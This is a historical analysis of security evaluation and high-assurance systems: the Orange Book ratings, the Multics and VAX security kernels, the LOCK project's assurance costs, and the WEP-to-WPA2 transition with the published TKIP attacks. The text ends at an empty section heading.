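B1 did have one carefully considered feature. Early drafts of the Orange Book let a program on a B1 system write classified data into a file that uncleared users could read. The final version forbade this so that application programmers would face the same rules at B1 as at B2. Customers could then have moved their applications to a stronger system with less rewriting, and might have reused a considerable share of their B1 work. The vendor could reuse its labels and the code that compared them, but it still had to restructure the underlying operating system.

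The first problems arose at the bottom of the scale. The 1982 draft named IBM's RACF package as a model for C2, but in 1984 the Center gave RACF a C1, the only one it ever awarded. Lipner recalls that RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones, because IBM's engineers thought the check would slow the system too much. Schaefer attributes the lower rating to auditing, which IBM let its customers turn off. Either way, IBM put performance ahead of a security requirement that its customers had not asked for.

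Evaluators and vendors then argued about the wording, including whether the controls had to cover the channels through which running programs exchange messages and whether they applied to machine-room operators, who could take the tapes. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. By the middle of the decade evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even for C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required little. Vendors hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, and the developers worked without them. This was expensive and contributed almost nothing to a later B2 system, because the documents described code that already existed instead of determining how the code would be divided.

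### The record

Lipner's table of completed evaluations gives the following totals.

| Class | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| All | 20 | 56 | 76 |

By 1990, seven years after the Orange Book first appeared, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. Multics dated from the 1960s, but its mandatory controls and SCOMP both came from the military research of the 1970s. Neither system had started at C2 and moved up to a higher class. The third evaluation at B2 or above was of a secure local network. Three products had reached B1, one of them twice.

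The twelve later evaluations at B2 and above mostly reflect decisions made years before, rather than a recovery. The NSA's Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, began development in 1984 and received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. New versions of SCOMP were evaluated again, as was Secure Xenix, a B2 system that IBM had built in the mid-1980s and then given to Walker's consulting company instead of marketing it. Lipner found no new projects aimed at B2 or above after the turn of the decade. All the figures count repeat evaluations of the same product, so the number of distinct systems is smaller.

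### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a federal committee on the security of government information systems issued a policy requiring agencies that handle national security information to use C2 systems. The Center promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy was meant to create government demand for this low security class and so fill the Evaluated Products List.

Lipner judges that the C2 requirement worked. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, and an agency could hardly buy a commercial one that had not been through a C2 evaluation. The dates make the policy's effect less certain. Vendors completed seven C2 evaluations in the four years to 1987, seven from 1988 to 1992, and 18 from 1993 to 1998. Slow evaluations could explain why the number rose only after 1992. But B1 evaluations also rose in the 1990s, though the policy had not asked for B1, so the C2 requirement was probably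 not the only cause of the increase.

A C2 rating was also a poor guide to the security of a computer in ordinary use. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that in the summer of 1996, the rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to stand-alone machines with their floppy drives disabled. Most buyers wanted a network connection. Still, the features C2 required, such as individual logins, audit logs and file access controls, are now common. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

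### Did the low class displace the high ones?

New work on the upper classes stopped after the government told its agencies that C2 was enough, and the timing suggests a connection. A developer told MacKenzie and Pottinger that requests for proposals would imply strong security, but the agency would then waive or weaken the requirement. An agency that can satisfy its policy with a standard product has little reason to pay for a slower, older one.

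Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, describes a project that aimed at A1. The developers completed their proofs and shipped the product, but never finished the evaluation. The software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the NSA did not want to repeat the work for a more portable version. In Smith's view the agency "did SELinux instead", a version of Linux with mandatory controls. Lipner thinks SELinux might have qualified for B1. If Smith is right, the NSA kept the labels and gave up the small, analysable core. This is one disappointed developer's reading of the agency's motives, but it describes the substitution that the lower classes, as training wheels, were supposed to prevent.

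The order of events counts against C2 as the main cause. IBM gave up selling its B2 system at about the time the policy appeared, and the Center seems to have adopted the slogan partly because so few high-class products existed. Digital Equipment cancelled its own A1 project in 1990 for lack of a market. Lipner was the manager responsible for that decision, so he knew the demand directly but also has some interest in concluding that it never existed.

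Outside the military, the evidence supports him. Companies don't divide their staff into Secret and Top Secret. Banks worried more about someone altering a transaction than reading it, but the Orange Book's mandatory controls were designed to keep data secret. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not need these controls and would not use them. The Center had counted on those customers to make it worthwhile for vendors to build systems for the upper classes.

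Military users had clearances and real secrets, but many disliked the controls too. During the Vietnam War the Pentagon used a system called ADEPT-50, which gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session. It also restricted the file to people allowed to see all of those sources. Schaefer, who worked with its users, recalls that they would save a file and then find they couldn't open it.

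The Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment tested mandatory controls on electronic mail. According to Lipner, a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model was almost unusable for messages at several levels, and people found it hard to use securely. An officer with a Secret message open, for example, would be unable to send an unclassified reply, because the model forbids writing to a lower level. The rule would block even a reply that said only "Thursday", since the system can't tell a harmless reply from a leak.

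Designers dealt with such cases by exempting certain programs, which they called trusted processes. Even a shared printer needs one, because the program that manages it must read Top Secret documents and also write to the queues for unclassified ones. Somebody has to verify each exempt program, since the mandatory rules no longer constrain it. The systems were unusable without these exemptions, even though the exemptions meant that the mathematical model no longer described what the systems did. Mandatory controls seem to have worked better where people's tasks were fixed. At an Air Force data centre, for instance, programmers with Secret clearances built models that analysts then ran on Top Secret data, and informal reports from the centre were favourable.

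Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, defended the model by arguing that one of its critics had confused two meanings of the word "model". In science and engineering, a model is an abstraction that helps people think about a problem, but the word has a different meaning in the foundations of mathematics. The distinction bears on whether the theorem attached to the model was ever meant to define security. It doesn't help the officer with the unclassified reply, because the rules themselves caused that problem.

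Schaefer puts much of the blame on the Center. Settling a disputed phrase could take months or years and tended to add requirements, which people called "criteria creep". Some vendors abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete before the evaluation ended. Schaefer believes this uncertainty about cost and time drove vendors away. The Center also set a poor example, since its director and most of its office chiefs would not use any commercial product on its own list.

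Government purchasing rules made matters worse. When the Air Force tried to specify a B2 operating system, a procurement officer refused, saying the requirement was anticompetitive because only Multics could meet it. The first vendor to reach a class could therefore find that buyers were not allowed to require it. Other buyers demanded A1 for sites where everyone was cleared for nearly everything and B1 would have been enough, and one asked for A2, which existed only in drafts.

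Schell wanted the government to pay for A1 evaluations and perhaps share the cost at B3, with vendors paying for the rest. Instead, the government paid for evaluations at every class, including C2, which needed the subsidy least. But cheaper evaluations would not have been enough to save the higher classes while vendors saw so few buyers.

The record is also hard to interpret because the Orange Book offered assurance and mandatory controls only as a package. A customer who wanted strong evidence for a simple system had no class to ask for. According to Schaefer, KVM/370, a secure version of an IBM hypervisor, met the architectural and verification requirements for A1. Its kernel kept virtual machines apart but couldn't identify the people using each one, so it could not hold individuals accountable as C2 required and would have received a D. Amazon's isolation engine, which also works with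 whole virtual machines, would presumably have met the same objection.

The failure of the upper classes is therefore better evidence that customers rejected mandatory controls than that they rejected assurance. Customers may well have been indifferent to both, since MacKenzie and Pottinger found that commercial users were not very concerned about Division C's low assurance. On balance, C2 had no healthy market for stronger systems to destroy, but it did remove the pressure that government purchasing might still have applied. Vendors who met C2's requirements were hardly any closer to B2 than before.

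Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. It made vendors more aware of security, but it also led researchers into unproductive work, and the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. Schaefer still defends the seven fixed classes but regrets how they were carried out. His regrets include the failure to state that some requirements mattered more than others. He thinks stating this might have allowed more A1 products to appear.

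### The Common Criteria and after

European countries had meanwhile set up their own schemes, partly because the American one was open only to US vendors. A company that sold in both the US and Europe had to have its products evaluated twice. In 1999 governments agreed to replace both with the Common Criteria, which largely followed the European practice of separating security functions from assurance. In principle, a vendor could now seek high assurance for a product with few security functions, an option that would have suited KVM/370.

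Schaefer considered this a step backwards. If every group of buyers can write its own combination of requirements, known as a protection profile, there may be many slightly different profiles that even experts find hard to compare. Ross Anderson observed that vendors also had reason to look for an undemanding laboratory. In its first years, the new scheme still involved piles of design documents and frequent rulings on what a requirement meant.

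From the late 1990s, independent researchers made a business of finding flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products withstood this scrutiny no better than others. By 2005, some of the national bodies that ran the scheme were questioning its value. They eventually concluded that the detailed examinations, for which vendors had produced so much documentation, brought no benefit, and replaced them with narrow lists of security features, each with tests to confirm that it works.

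In early 2014 the American body that succeeded the Computer Security Center applied this reasoning to operating systems. It stated that broad evaluations did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specified features. By then the only product from the Orange Book's upper classes still on sale was a descendant of SCOMP.

The Common Criteria separated security functions from assurance, but standard protection profiles have since brought back some of the bundling, as *Musings on a Book of Orange* notes. The paper calls the original bundling the Orange Book's downfall, because it rested on the assumption that everyone who needed high assurance also needed multilevel security. A standard profile spares buyers from comparing hundreds of private ones, which was Schell's reason for having classes. But the classes also gave a vendor credit for restructuring its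 system. Under the 2014 policy, American evaluators test the listed features of an operating system, and a vendor that rebuilds it around a small, analysable core earns no higher grade.

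## High-assurance systems that found no market

A few organisations skipped the lower classes and designed for the most capable attackers from the start. Three of these projects are well documented: an attempt to rebuild Multics for the US Air Force in the 1970s, a security kernel for Digital Equipment's VAX computers in the 1980s, and LOCK, the A1 project that Smith believed the NSA had dropped in favour of SELinux. Their engineers solved most of the technical problems, but none of the projects led to a general-purpose high-assurance system that people bought.

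### The Multics kernel

Multics was a promising candidate because its designers had cared about security since 1965. In the early 1970s the Air Force paid Honeywell, which made Multics, to add labels and mandatory controls. Roger Schell led the Air Force side of this effort, Project Guardian. Multicians, a website about Multics history, describes the work as a natural extension that also brought Honeywell's developers money they needed.

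Honeywell called these controls the Access Isolation Mechanism. The Air Force installed the enhanced version of Multics at its Data Services Center, and Honeywell later made the controls part of the standard product.

The Air Force meant this version of Multics to be a step towards a stronger one. In *Thirty Years Later*, a retrospective on their own security evaluation of Multics, Karger and Schell (2002) wrote that the enhancements had made the system fit for a "relatively benign" environment. They thought it needed restructuring around a small, verifiable kernel to withstand professional attackers.

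A team at MIT began work on that restructuring in 1974. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) describes two obstacles. The programs that could compromise security totaled about 54,000 lines, which perhaps a hundred or more programmers had worked on, and an auditor would have had no simple model of security to check them against.

The plan was to write formal specifications for a smaller kernel, prove that they matched the Bell-LaPadula model, and then rewrite the central part of the system to fit them. Since nobody could yet prove so much code correct, small teams of experts would also try to understand every statement in it, and hired attackers would try to break in.

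The MIT team first looked for kernel code that didn't need to be trusted. They moved out the dynamic linker, which connects a program to the routines it calls. This removed 2,000 lines from the kernel and 11% of the points at which user programs could call it. Of the 10,000 lines that handled logins and accounting, fewer than 1,000 had to stay. The team expected 7,000 lines of network code to shrink to under 1,000, and estimated that all the changes could cut the kernel by about half.

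The remaining code was hard to analyse because its parts depended on one another in loops. For example, when a program needed data that was still on disk, the memory manager relied on the process manager to run another program in the meantime. But the process manager relied on the memory manager to fetch its records of idle programs. An auditor couldn't show either part was correct without assuming the other was. The team worked out a design in which each layer depended only on those beneath it.

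Some of the complexity came from features that users relied on. Multics didn't charge for file pages that contained only zeros, so programmers created files at the largest size they might need and filled them in later. But when a program read one of the empty pages, the system had to allocate real memory and update the accounts. Reading a file could therefore change a record on the other side of a security boundary, which breaks the rule against writing down. Changing the billing rule would have simplified the kernel but raised the cost of existing programs.

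A separate estimate in the MIT report, which counts the code differently, puts the kernel at 44,439 lines, down from 101,623. The interim version's Access Isolation Mechanism accounts for 924 of the kernel's lines, so by this measure only about 2% of the kernel was reused from earlier work. However, the mechanism also gave the MIT team a base for its experiments and gave the Air Force experience of using mandatory controls.

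The Air Force suspended the kernel work in October 1976, before anyone had verified the specifications or started the rewrite. The MIT report gives no reason. The interim version may have contributed, since a sponsor that already has a working system has less reason to pay for a replacement. But the Office of the Secretary of Defense reportedly cancelled the other security projects at the same Air Force division that year, which suggests a wider cut. The programming itself would have been manageable. Eight people each writing the usual 200 lines a month could have produced a further reduced kernel of 38,000 lines in about two years, according to the report, though that estimate left out the proofs.

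Multics stayed in service with its interim controls and later received a B2 rating. The controls were a useful stopgap for years, but Honeywell never built the system they were meant to prepare for.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital tried both strategies. In 1980 its engineers built a prototype of security enhancements for VMS, the main operating system on its VAX computers, and Digital later shipped them in VMS itself and in an add-on product. Other engineers set out to build a system that would reach A1. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, described that system in 1990, shortly before Digital cancelled it.

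Digital first considered writing a new kernel and running a VMS emulator on top of it, so that customers could keep their programs. The emulator would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself, and Digital would have had to update it every time VMS changed. Customers who preferred Unix would have needed a second emulator. The engineers decided that the market for A1 systems was too small to support those costs.

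They chose to imitate the computer instead, with a virtual machine monitor (now usually called a hypervisor) that gives each operating system what looks like its own VAX. A processor's interface is simpler than an operating system's and changes less often. VMS and ULTRIX, Digital's version of Unix, could run above the monitor with their usual applications, while the monitor separated virtual machines with different classifications. It managed whole virtual machines and virtual disks, and left files and programs to the operating systems. An attacker who took control of VMS in one virtual machine could reach another only through a disk that the two shared.

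The VAX processor wasn't suited to this. A monitor stays in control only if the processor interrupts a program and calls the monitor whenever the program tries to read or change the machine's privileged state. Several VAX instructions revealed that state without calling the monitor. Digital changed the processor's microcode, the built-in program that carries out each instruction, so that these instructions either called the monitor or returned the answer a real VAX would have given.

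Privilege levels caused another problem. The VAX had four, VMS used all of them, and the monitor needed the most powerful one. The engineers ran the two most powerful levels of each virtual machine, kernel and executive, at the real machine's executive level. This removed the barrier between the two, but that barrier had never provided security, because VMS let any executive-level program promote itself to kernel level.

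Applications could run as before, but the operating systems needed some changes. VAX software controlled disks and printers by reading and writing special memory addresses, and imitating every such access would have been slow. The engineers wrote new device drivers that sent the monitor a single request for each whole operation. This took a few engineer-years, about as much work as supporting any new VAX model.

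The monitor was fast and reliable enough for Digital's own developers. On a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers did their editing, compiling and document formatting in virtual machines on a single VAX 8800. As far as the team knew, no earlier security kernel had supported its own development.

Strong isolation still left covert channels based on timing. Suppose a Top Secret virtual machine uses a disk heavily to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0. An unclassified virtual machine that shares the disk can read the message by timing its own requests. Wei-Ming Hu, who worked on the project, devised "fuzzy time", which adds random variation to the clocks and to when a virtual machine learns that a disk operation has finished. The receiver can no longer measure short delays accurately.

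The engineers' paper can't settle whether Lipner was right that the system had no market, since they wrote it before the 1990 cancellation and described the kernel as research that Digital had not committed to selling. But they had already assumed a small market when they chose the design. Many customers could also have shown interest without buying, like the agencies that waived their own security requirements.

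The system also had limits that would have put buyers off. Each network line could carry only one classification. The monitor didn't run on the VAX 8820, 8830 or 8840, because their microcode and consoles differed from those of the models it supported. The team had also expected the government to restrict exports of the emulator design, and an A1 monitor would presumably have faced the same restrictions. Digital would then have had to keep selling ordinary VMS abroad and maintain two products.

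The hypervisor architecture outlasted Digital's product and was standard in data centres by the time *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) described what the project had taught about layering and keeping a kernel small. Companies had bought hypervisors mainly to make better use of their servers. Amazon's isolation engine later met that commercial demand and came with the kind of evidence that Digital's engineers had been trying to supply.

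### What assurance cost on LOCK

The NSA's Computer Security Center started LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, to meet or exceed the A1 requirements. Honeywell won the contract in 1987 and two years later spun the team off as a company, Secure Computing. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) gives unusually good figures on the cost of assurance in LOCK, because government contractors have to record their staff's hours.

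LOCK ran a version of Unix on top of its trusted software, and a separate processor decided whether to allow each access. Fewer than 1,000 lines of code ran in the main processor's most privileged mode, but the whole trusted computing base was about 116,000 lines. The government wanted at least 80% of the performance of a comparable Unix machine, and LOCK reached about 97%, partly because of the separate processor.

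The table shows the hours spent on software, without programme management or hardware.

| Work | Ordinary development, hours | Added for high assurance, hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing base | 64,448 | 37,581 | 58% |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 6,582 | 34% |
| Unix layer | 18,250 | 0 | 0% |
| System engineering, integration and testing | 65,040 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 167,228 | 44,163 | 26% |

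High assurance therefore took about a fifth of all the hours. Smith thinks the 58% may be somewhat too high, because part of the general engineering and testing also belonged to the trusted software. On the other hand, LOCK never completed its A1 evaluation, and the team had matched its specifications to the code only for the data structures and two of the kernel's services. The hours also don't measure the difficulty of hiring. Productive members of a formal assurance team usually had graduate degrees, and experienced leaders were very rare.

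Even with those corrections, an extra quarter in labour costs does not explain why high-assurance systems sold so badly. Software buyers often pay far larger premiums for a product they want. The whole project had cost about $23 million by 1992, and a company that sells only a few systems has to recover all its costs from those few buyers, whether or not it does any proofs.

### What the proofs found

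The next table shows which activities found the flaws in LOCK's multilevel security, the controls that keep classifications apart.

| Activity | Share of flaws found | Share of effort on these activities |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Formal specifications | 25% | 27% |
| Proofs | 25% | 8% |
| Matching specifications to code | 18% | 12% |
| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

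The three formal activities (all except system specifications and testing) found 68% of the flaws. The proofs seem to have found many flaws for little effort, but they require the formal specifications. Together, the proofs and formal specifications found half the flaws and took 35% of the effort.

These figures probably overstate the value of the formal work, because LOCK was a research project and its team did relatively little testing. When the developers of a later product first tested access between security levels systematically, they found numerous flaws in the same mechanisms. Nobody knows how many of the flaws the proofs exposed would have escaped thorough testing. But the proofs tended to reveal mistakes in the requirements or design, which were more serious and took more work to correct than the flaws testers usually found.

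The tools of the time also limited the value of proofs. About 61% of the formal text was intermediate steps that served only to help the proof checker. The checker was so slow that one mathematician used three computers at once. The team had doubts about its soundness, but the results were too long to check by hand. The mathematicians had more success with proofs written for colleagues to read, which gave more insight into why the design was secure, though a human reader might miss an error.

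### From LOCK to a mail guard

By the time the follow-on contract ended, LOCK was, in Smith's words, "a solution looking for a problem". Its designers had planned for many users at text terminals, as the Orange Book implicitly did. They left out windows and graphics and assumed they could add networking later, which the company eventually did with its own money. Meanwhile, military offices had bought ordinary PCs and built a separate network for each classification. People moved files between networks on disks.

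These separate networks created a small market for guards, machines that control what passes between two networks. Secure Computing turned LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which carried email between Secret and unclassified networks. Before sending a message out, a user on the Secret side had to review it and confirm that it contained nothing classified.

The conversion cost about $9 million over two years. Roughly half the development effort went into making LOCK faster and more reliable, a quarter into new software and the rest into testing. LOCK had been too unreliable for serious use, but the guard could run for weeks under load. In one 90-day period, the staff found about 205 flaws in it, of which only 24 were in multilevel security. The assurance team found most of those 24, but had not been asked to look for the ordinary faults that make a machine crash.

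The proofs were also poorly suited to the system's new use as a guard. A guard has to pass information from Secret to unclassified, which multilevel security forbids, so its mail software bypassed those controls. The formal analysis of the first version showed that the system enforced the policy except where privileged software bypassed it, but did not establish whether the guard released only reviewed messages. The developers later extended the formal policy to cover the guard's behaviour, which made the proofs relevant again.

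LOCK did have a mechanism, called type enforcement, that suited a guard. It sorts running programs into domains and data into types, and a table lists what each domain may do with each type. No user or administrator can override the table. Suppose the table lets only the review program turn a message of type "draft" into an "approved" one, and lets the program connected to the unclassified network read only approved messages. Every message must then go through review, even if an attacker takes over the mail program on either side.

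The guard reached its first users in 1994 without an A1 rating, because Secure Computing was a struggling new company and could not risk the cost of the evaluation. The company gave its specifications and analyses directly to customers, who used them, along with independent testing, to decide whether to connect the guard to classified networks. The evidence was therefore useful without a rating, but only to buyers with the expertise to judge it.

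### What reached the commercial market

In late 1994, Secure Computing announced Sidewinder, a firewall for companies connecting to the internet. A firewall has much the same job as a guard, and Smith describes Sidewinder as a commercial product with essentially the same architecture. Type enforcement confined each program that handled internet traffic, so an attacker who broke into the mail program could not use it to change the rest of the firewall.

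But Sidewinder ran on a modified version of BSD, an ordinary Unix system. Customers got the mandatory table without LOCK's separate processor, its small privileged kernel or its proofs. An attacker who found a flaw in the BSD kernel might have been able to switch the table off. Similarly, SELinux uses type enforcement as its central mechanism but depends on the correctness of the whole Linux kernel. It has spread to a vast number of servers and phones.

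What survived was therefore mostly a security feature, type enforcement, without the assurance. Secure Computing's work also reversed the usual hope that incremental security will lead to high assurance. The expensive high-assurance project came first, and its most successful result was an improvement to ordinary systems. Users of those systems benefited because type enforcement limits the damage from many common attacks, but this didn't bring back the buyers for a small, verified core.

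### The timing problem

LOCK's first useful product arrived seven years after the contract began. Digital started planning its security work in 1979 and still had no A1 rating in 1990. Both teams had to choose hardware early, then gathered evidence about designs that customers were beginning to outgrow. Smith believed the small company that supplied LOCK's hardware had since left the business.

An ordinary vendor can move its software to a new machine, test it again and sell it, but a high-assurance vendor may also have to revise specifications and proofs and return to the evaluators. Meanwhile, the new hardware ages too. This delay can do more damage than the labour cost of assurance. Customers might pay a quarter more for a system that suits their work, but few will buy one designed for terminals they no longer use.

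LOCK's managers tried to save time by having programmers write the code while mathematicians were still working on the specifications and proofs. Some of the flaws the mathematicians found then forced changes to finished code. The managers could have waited for the mathematics, but they knew that long delays could get a project cancelled.

Architecture can reduce the problem. When Secure Computing added networking to LOCK, it put almost all the network software outside the trusted computing base, so the formal specification hardly changed. Digital's design also let customers install new versions of applications without changing the kernel, although the kernel depended on the microcode of particular VAX models. A small core is easier to analyse, and it is also easier to keep up to date if the parts most likely to change are outside it.

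Better timing would not have created demand outside government. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) points out that a business can usually recover from a leak by paying to repair the damage, which limits what it will spend on secrecy. An army whose enemy has learned to detect its stealth aircraft may be unable to recover at any price. High costs and the small number of such customers kept multilevel security out of commercial products.

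### The systems that survived

SCOMP and Gemini's GEMSOS kernel both completed A1 evaluations and stayed on sale, but Smith found that neither attracted buyers outside a narrow defence market. SCOMP came out of the same Air Force programme as the Multics kernel. Honeywell's *Project Guardian Semi-Annual Progress Report* (1976) covers work on its security kernel and on ruggedised hardware to run it. Honeywell was building a new, smaller system, while the MIT team was trying to cut down a large one already in use.

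SCOMP's successors, the XTS series, moved to Intel processors and were rated B3 instead of A1. Their makers kept the structure but gave up some of the formal evidence. Customers used them mostly as guards between networks. Other secure products, including the NSA's Blacker, used GEMSOS as a component.

Buyers of such machines had reasons that companies rarely have. Anyone who set up a system that leaked classified data could face serious legal penalties, and Smith heard defence officials call multilevel computers "felony boxes". A guard or an encryption device also does one job for years, usually out of its users' sight. Its owner can put up with an old interface and few applications, but office workers choosing a desktop computer would not.

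## Wi-Fi encryption and its stopgap for old hardware

Unlike military mail guards, Wi-Fi equipment spread to millions of homes and offices within a few years. Its first encryption failed almost completely. The engineers who repaired it chose a stopgap, said it was temporary, and worked on its replacement at the same time.

### How WEP failed

The engineering association IEEE writes 802.11, the standard behind Wi-Fi. The first version, in 1997, included Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), which was meant to make a radio link about as private as a wired one. WEP used the cipher RC4, which turns a key into a long string of random-looking bits called a keystream. The sender combines the keystream with the message bit by bit, and the receiver generates the same keystream to recover the message.

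Two packets must never share a keystream. If they do, an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted packets to cancel out the keystream, then use knowledge of one message to read the other. WEP added a changing 24-bit number, the initialisation vector, to the key for each packet. That allows about 16.8 million values, which a network sending 1,000 packets a second would use up in under five hours. Microsoft's *The Cable Guy* (2004) noted that WEP had no way to refresh the key when that happened.

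WEP's checksum was also weak, because it used no secret key and was linear. An attacker who flipped a bit of an encrypted message could work out which bits of the encrypted checksum to flip so that the checksum still matched. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, blamed such flaws on the misuse of standard cryptographic components. Worse, the first byte of the keystream was correlated with the key, so an eavesdropper could recover the key. By January 2002 a free program called AirSnort did this automatically.

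### What the old chips could run

The IEEE committee planned a new protocol, later named CCMP, based on the much stronger cipher AES, but existing devices couldn't run it. The chip maker Intersil asked the cryptographer Niels Ferguson to help with an interim protocol for those devices, and Ferguson (2002) described the limits in *Michael*.

Most Wi-Fi devices had two processors. One belonged to the laptop or access point (the base station that devices connect to). The other was on the radio chip and ran only about 10 million instructions a second. Laptops had processing power to spare, but using it meant rewriting drivers for many combinations of computer and operating system. There were only a handful of radio chip designs, so new firmware for them could reach most of the devices already in use.

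The radio chips performed RC4 in dedicated circuits. Encrypting in software instead would have slowed networks unacceptably, especially at access points, which often had weak main processors. Any protocol that old devices could run therefore had to keep RC4.

### What TKIP kept and added

The interim protocol was the Temporal Key Integrity Protocol (TKIP). It kept RC4, and it kept WEP's checksum because many chips could not omit it. A TKIP packet was in effect a WEP packet prepared more carefully, and the old circuits encrypted it as before.

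The first addition was per-packet key mixing. TKIP computes a new RC4 key for every packet from a temporary session key, the sender's address and the packet's 48-bit number. It does this in two phases to reduce the load on the processor. The first phase uses the upper 32 bits of the number, and its result can be reused for 65,536 packets. Only the second phase, which uses the lower 16 bits, has to run for every packet.

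The packet number is also a sequence counter. Receivers reject packets with an old number, which stops an attacker from resending a recorded packet. At 1,000 packets a second, the numbers would last almost 9,000 years.

Ferguson called the integrity check "the hard problem". A general-purpose check would have had at least 80 bits of strength, but he aimed for 20 in his design, Michael. It needed an estimated 13 clock cycles per byte on the radio chip. At a typical 11 million cycles a second, a processor that did nothing else could check about 6.8 megabits a second, slightly more than the roughly 6 that real networks carried. Doug Whiting's rival proposal was provably secure, but it depended on multiplication, which was slow on the 386 and 486 processors in some access points. Lookup tables could replace the multiplication, but they would have taken up 400 kilobytes in an access point with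 200 users.

With a 20-bit check, an attacker who sent 1,000 forged packets a second could expect one to pass in about nine minutes. Ferguson proposed shutting the network down as often as necessary to keep failed checks below one a minute, which increased the expected time to a year. In the final version, an access point that records two failures within a minute blocks all its TKIP users for the next minute.

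The rule made it easy for vandals to disable a network. Ferguson accepted this because anyone can jam a radio link anyway. The rule seems to have still been a nuisance in 2015. In the IETF mailing-list thread *The wireless network appears to have been compromised and will be disabled*, people at an internet standards meeting discussed a one-minute outage, and one reply brought up TKIP.

Ferguson listed the design's "major cryptographic sins", including marginal security and an untested algorithm. He defended them by arguing that a stronger check would slow networks down, which would lead more administrators to switch security off. He also called TKIP "a kludge" and wanted it phased out as soon as possible.

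### The specified successor

The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies products, announced the stopgap in October 2002 under the name Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA). Its chairman told InternetNews (*WPA*) that the full standard was about a year away, which was "a little too long" to wait. Griffith (2003) reported in *Intersil Provides WPA for PRISM* that Intersil had the retrofit software ready for all its chipsets by mid-December.

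The full standard, 802.11i, followed in mid-2004. It took what O'Reilly's *802.11i* calls a "two-track approach", with TKIP for old hardware and CCMP for new. The Alliance certified products with CCMP as WPA2. Wi-Fi vendors could read the specification for their next step, while many Orange Book vendors had only an intention to reach a higher rating.

The engineers also avoided taking time away from the successor to improve the stopgap. In November 2002 a correspondent suggested a stronger version of Michael for newer, faster equipment. Ferguson (2002), in *DOS attack on WPA 802.11?*, replied that this would take a couple of months and a lot of money that should go into the AES protocols. New hardware could be built to run AES and receive the finished protocol as a software update.

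Only part of WPA was reused in WPA2. CCMP, WPA2's encryption protocol, used neither RC4 nor Michael. But WPA was a subset of the unfinished 802.11i, and both used the same four-way handshake, an exchange of messages in which a device and an access point agree on session keys. Wi-Fi still uses that handshake today. Reuse can also carry flaws forward, and researchers later found that attackers could interfere with the handshake to make WPA2 devices reinstall an old key. WPA2 greatly improved encryption, but it did not provide high assurance.

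From 2006 the Wi-Fi Alliance refused to certify any product without WPA2. In 2009 it barred TKIP from connections using 802.11n, a faster version of Wi-Fi, according to *WLAN problems arising from the continued use of WPA / TKIP*, guidance from Jisc, Britain's education network. People who bought new equipment for its speed therefore got AES even if they did not care about it.

| Year | Standards and certification | Published attacks |
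|---|---|---|
| 2001 | | Key recovery from WEP traffic |
| 2002–2003 | WPA announced, then first products certified | |
| 2004 | 802.11i completed, WEP deprecated, WPA2 introduced | Weaknesses in TKIP's key mixing and in Michael |
| 2006 | WPA2 compulsory for certification | |
| 2008 | | First practical attack on TKIP, 12–15 minutes |
| 2009 | TKIP barred with 802.11n | Forgery in about one minute |
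| 2012 | TKIP deprecated by IEEE | |
| 2018 | WPA3 certification begins | |
| 2019 | | Recovery of the Michael key in 1–4 minutes |

Sources disagree about the 2012 date. Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef (2019), in *Practical Side-Channel Attacks against WPA-TKIP*, wrote that IEEE had still not deprecated TKIP, but an IEEE committee paper (2017) describes it as already marked "Deprecated". The committee paper is the better evidence because it is IEEE's own record.

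### How the attacks used what TKIP had kept

Martin Beck and Erik Tews published the first practical attack, which relied on the old checksum. The attacker captures an encrypted packet, cuts off its last byte, guesses that byte's value, adjusts the checksum to fit the guess and sends the shortened packet to the victim's device. If the guess is wrong, the checksum fails and the device silently drops the packet. If the guess is right, the checksum passes but Michael fails, and the device reports the failure to the access point. This report was meant to trigger the shutdown rule, but the attacker can also use it to confirm the guess.

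The attacker has to wait a minute after each correct guess to avoid a shutdown. The last 12 bytes of a packet hold the Michael value and the checksum, so recovering them takes 12 to 15 minutes. Most of a short network-management packet is predictable, and the attacker can work out the rest. Michael can be run in reverse, so the message and its Michael value reveal the Michael key. The sequence counter should have stopped the altered packets, but a later feature for prioritising traffic gave each priority level its own counter, and an attacker could use a level with little traffic.

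Ferguson's estimate of a year assumed that an attacker would have to forge a whole packet at once and that the encryption around Michael would hold. Beck and Tews could work byte by byte, though they could forge only a few short packets. *Keys through ARQ* (2010) describes a version of their attack that took about a minute and didn't need the priority feature, and *Enhanced TKIP Michael Attacks* (2014) extended the original to arbitrary packets sent to the victim. Devices could stop sending failure reports, but Schepers and colleagues found other signals, for instance in how devices manage power, and could also attack access points.

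Even so, the stopgap lasted about six years before the first practical attack, and new certified products had to support WPA2 for the last two of those years. Owners who replaced their equipment at a normal pace and turned off the old mode were never exposed to it.

### How long the tail has been

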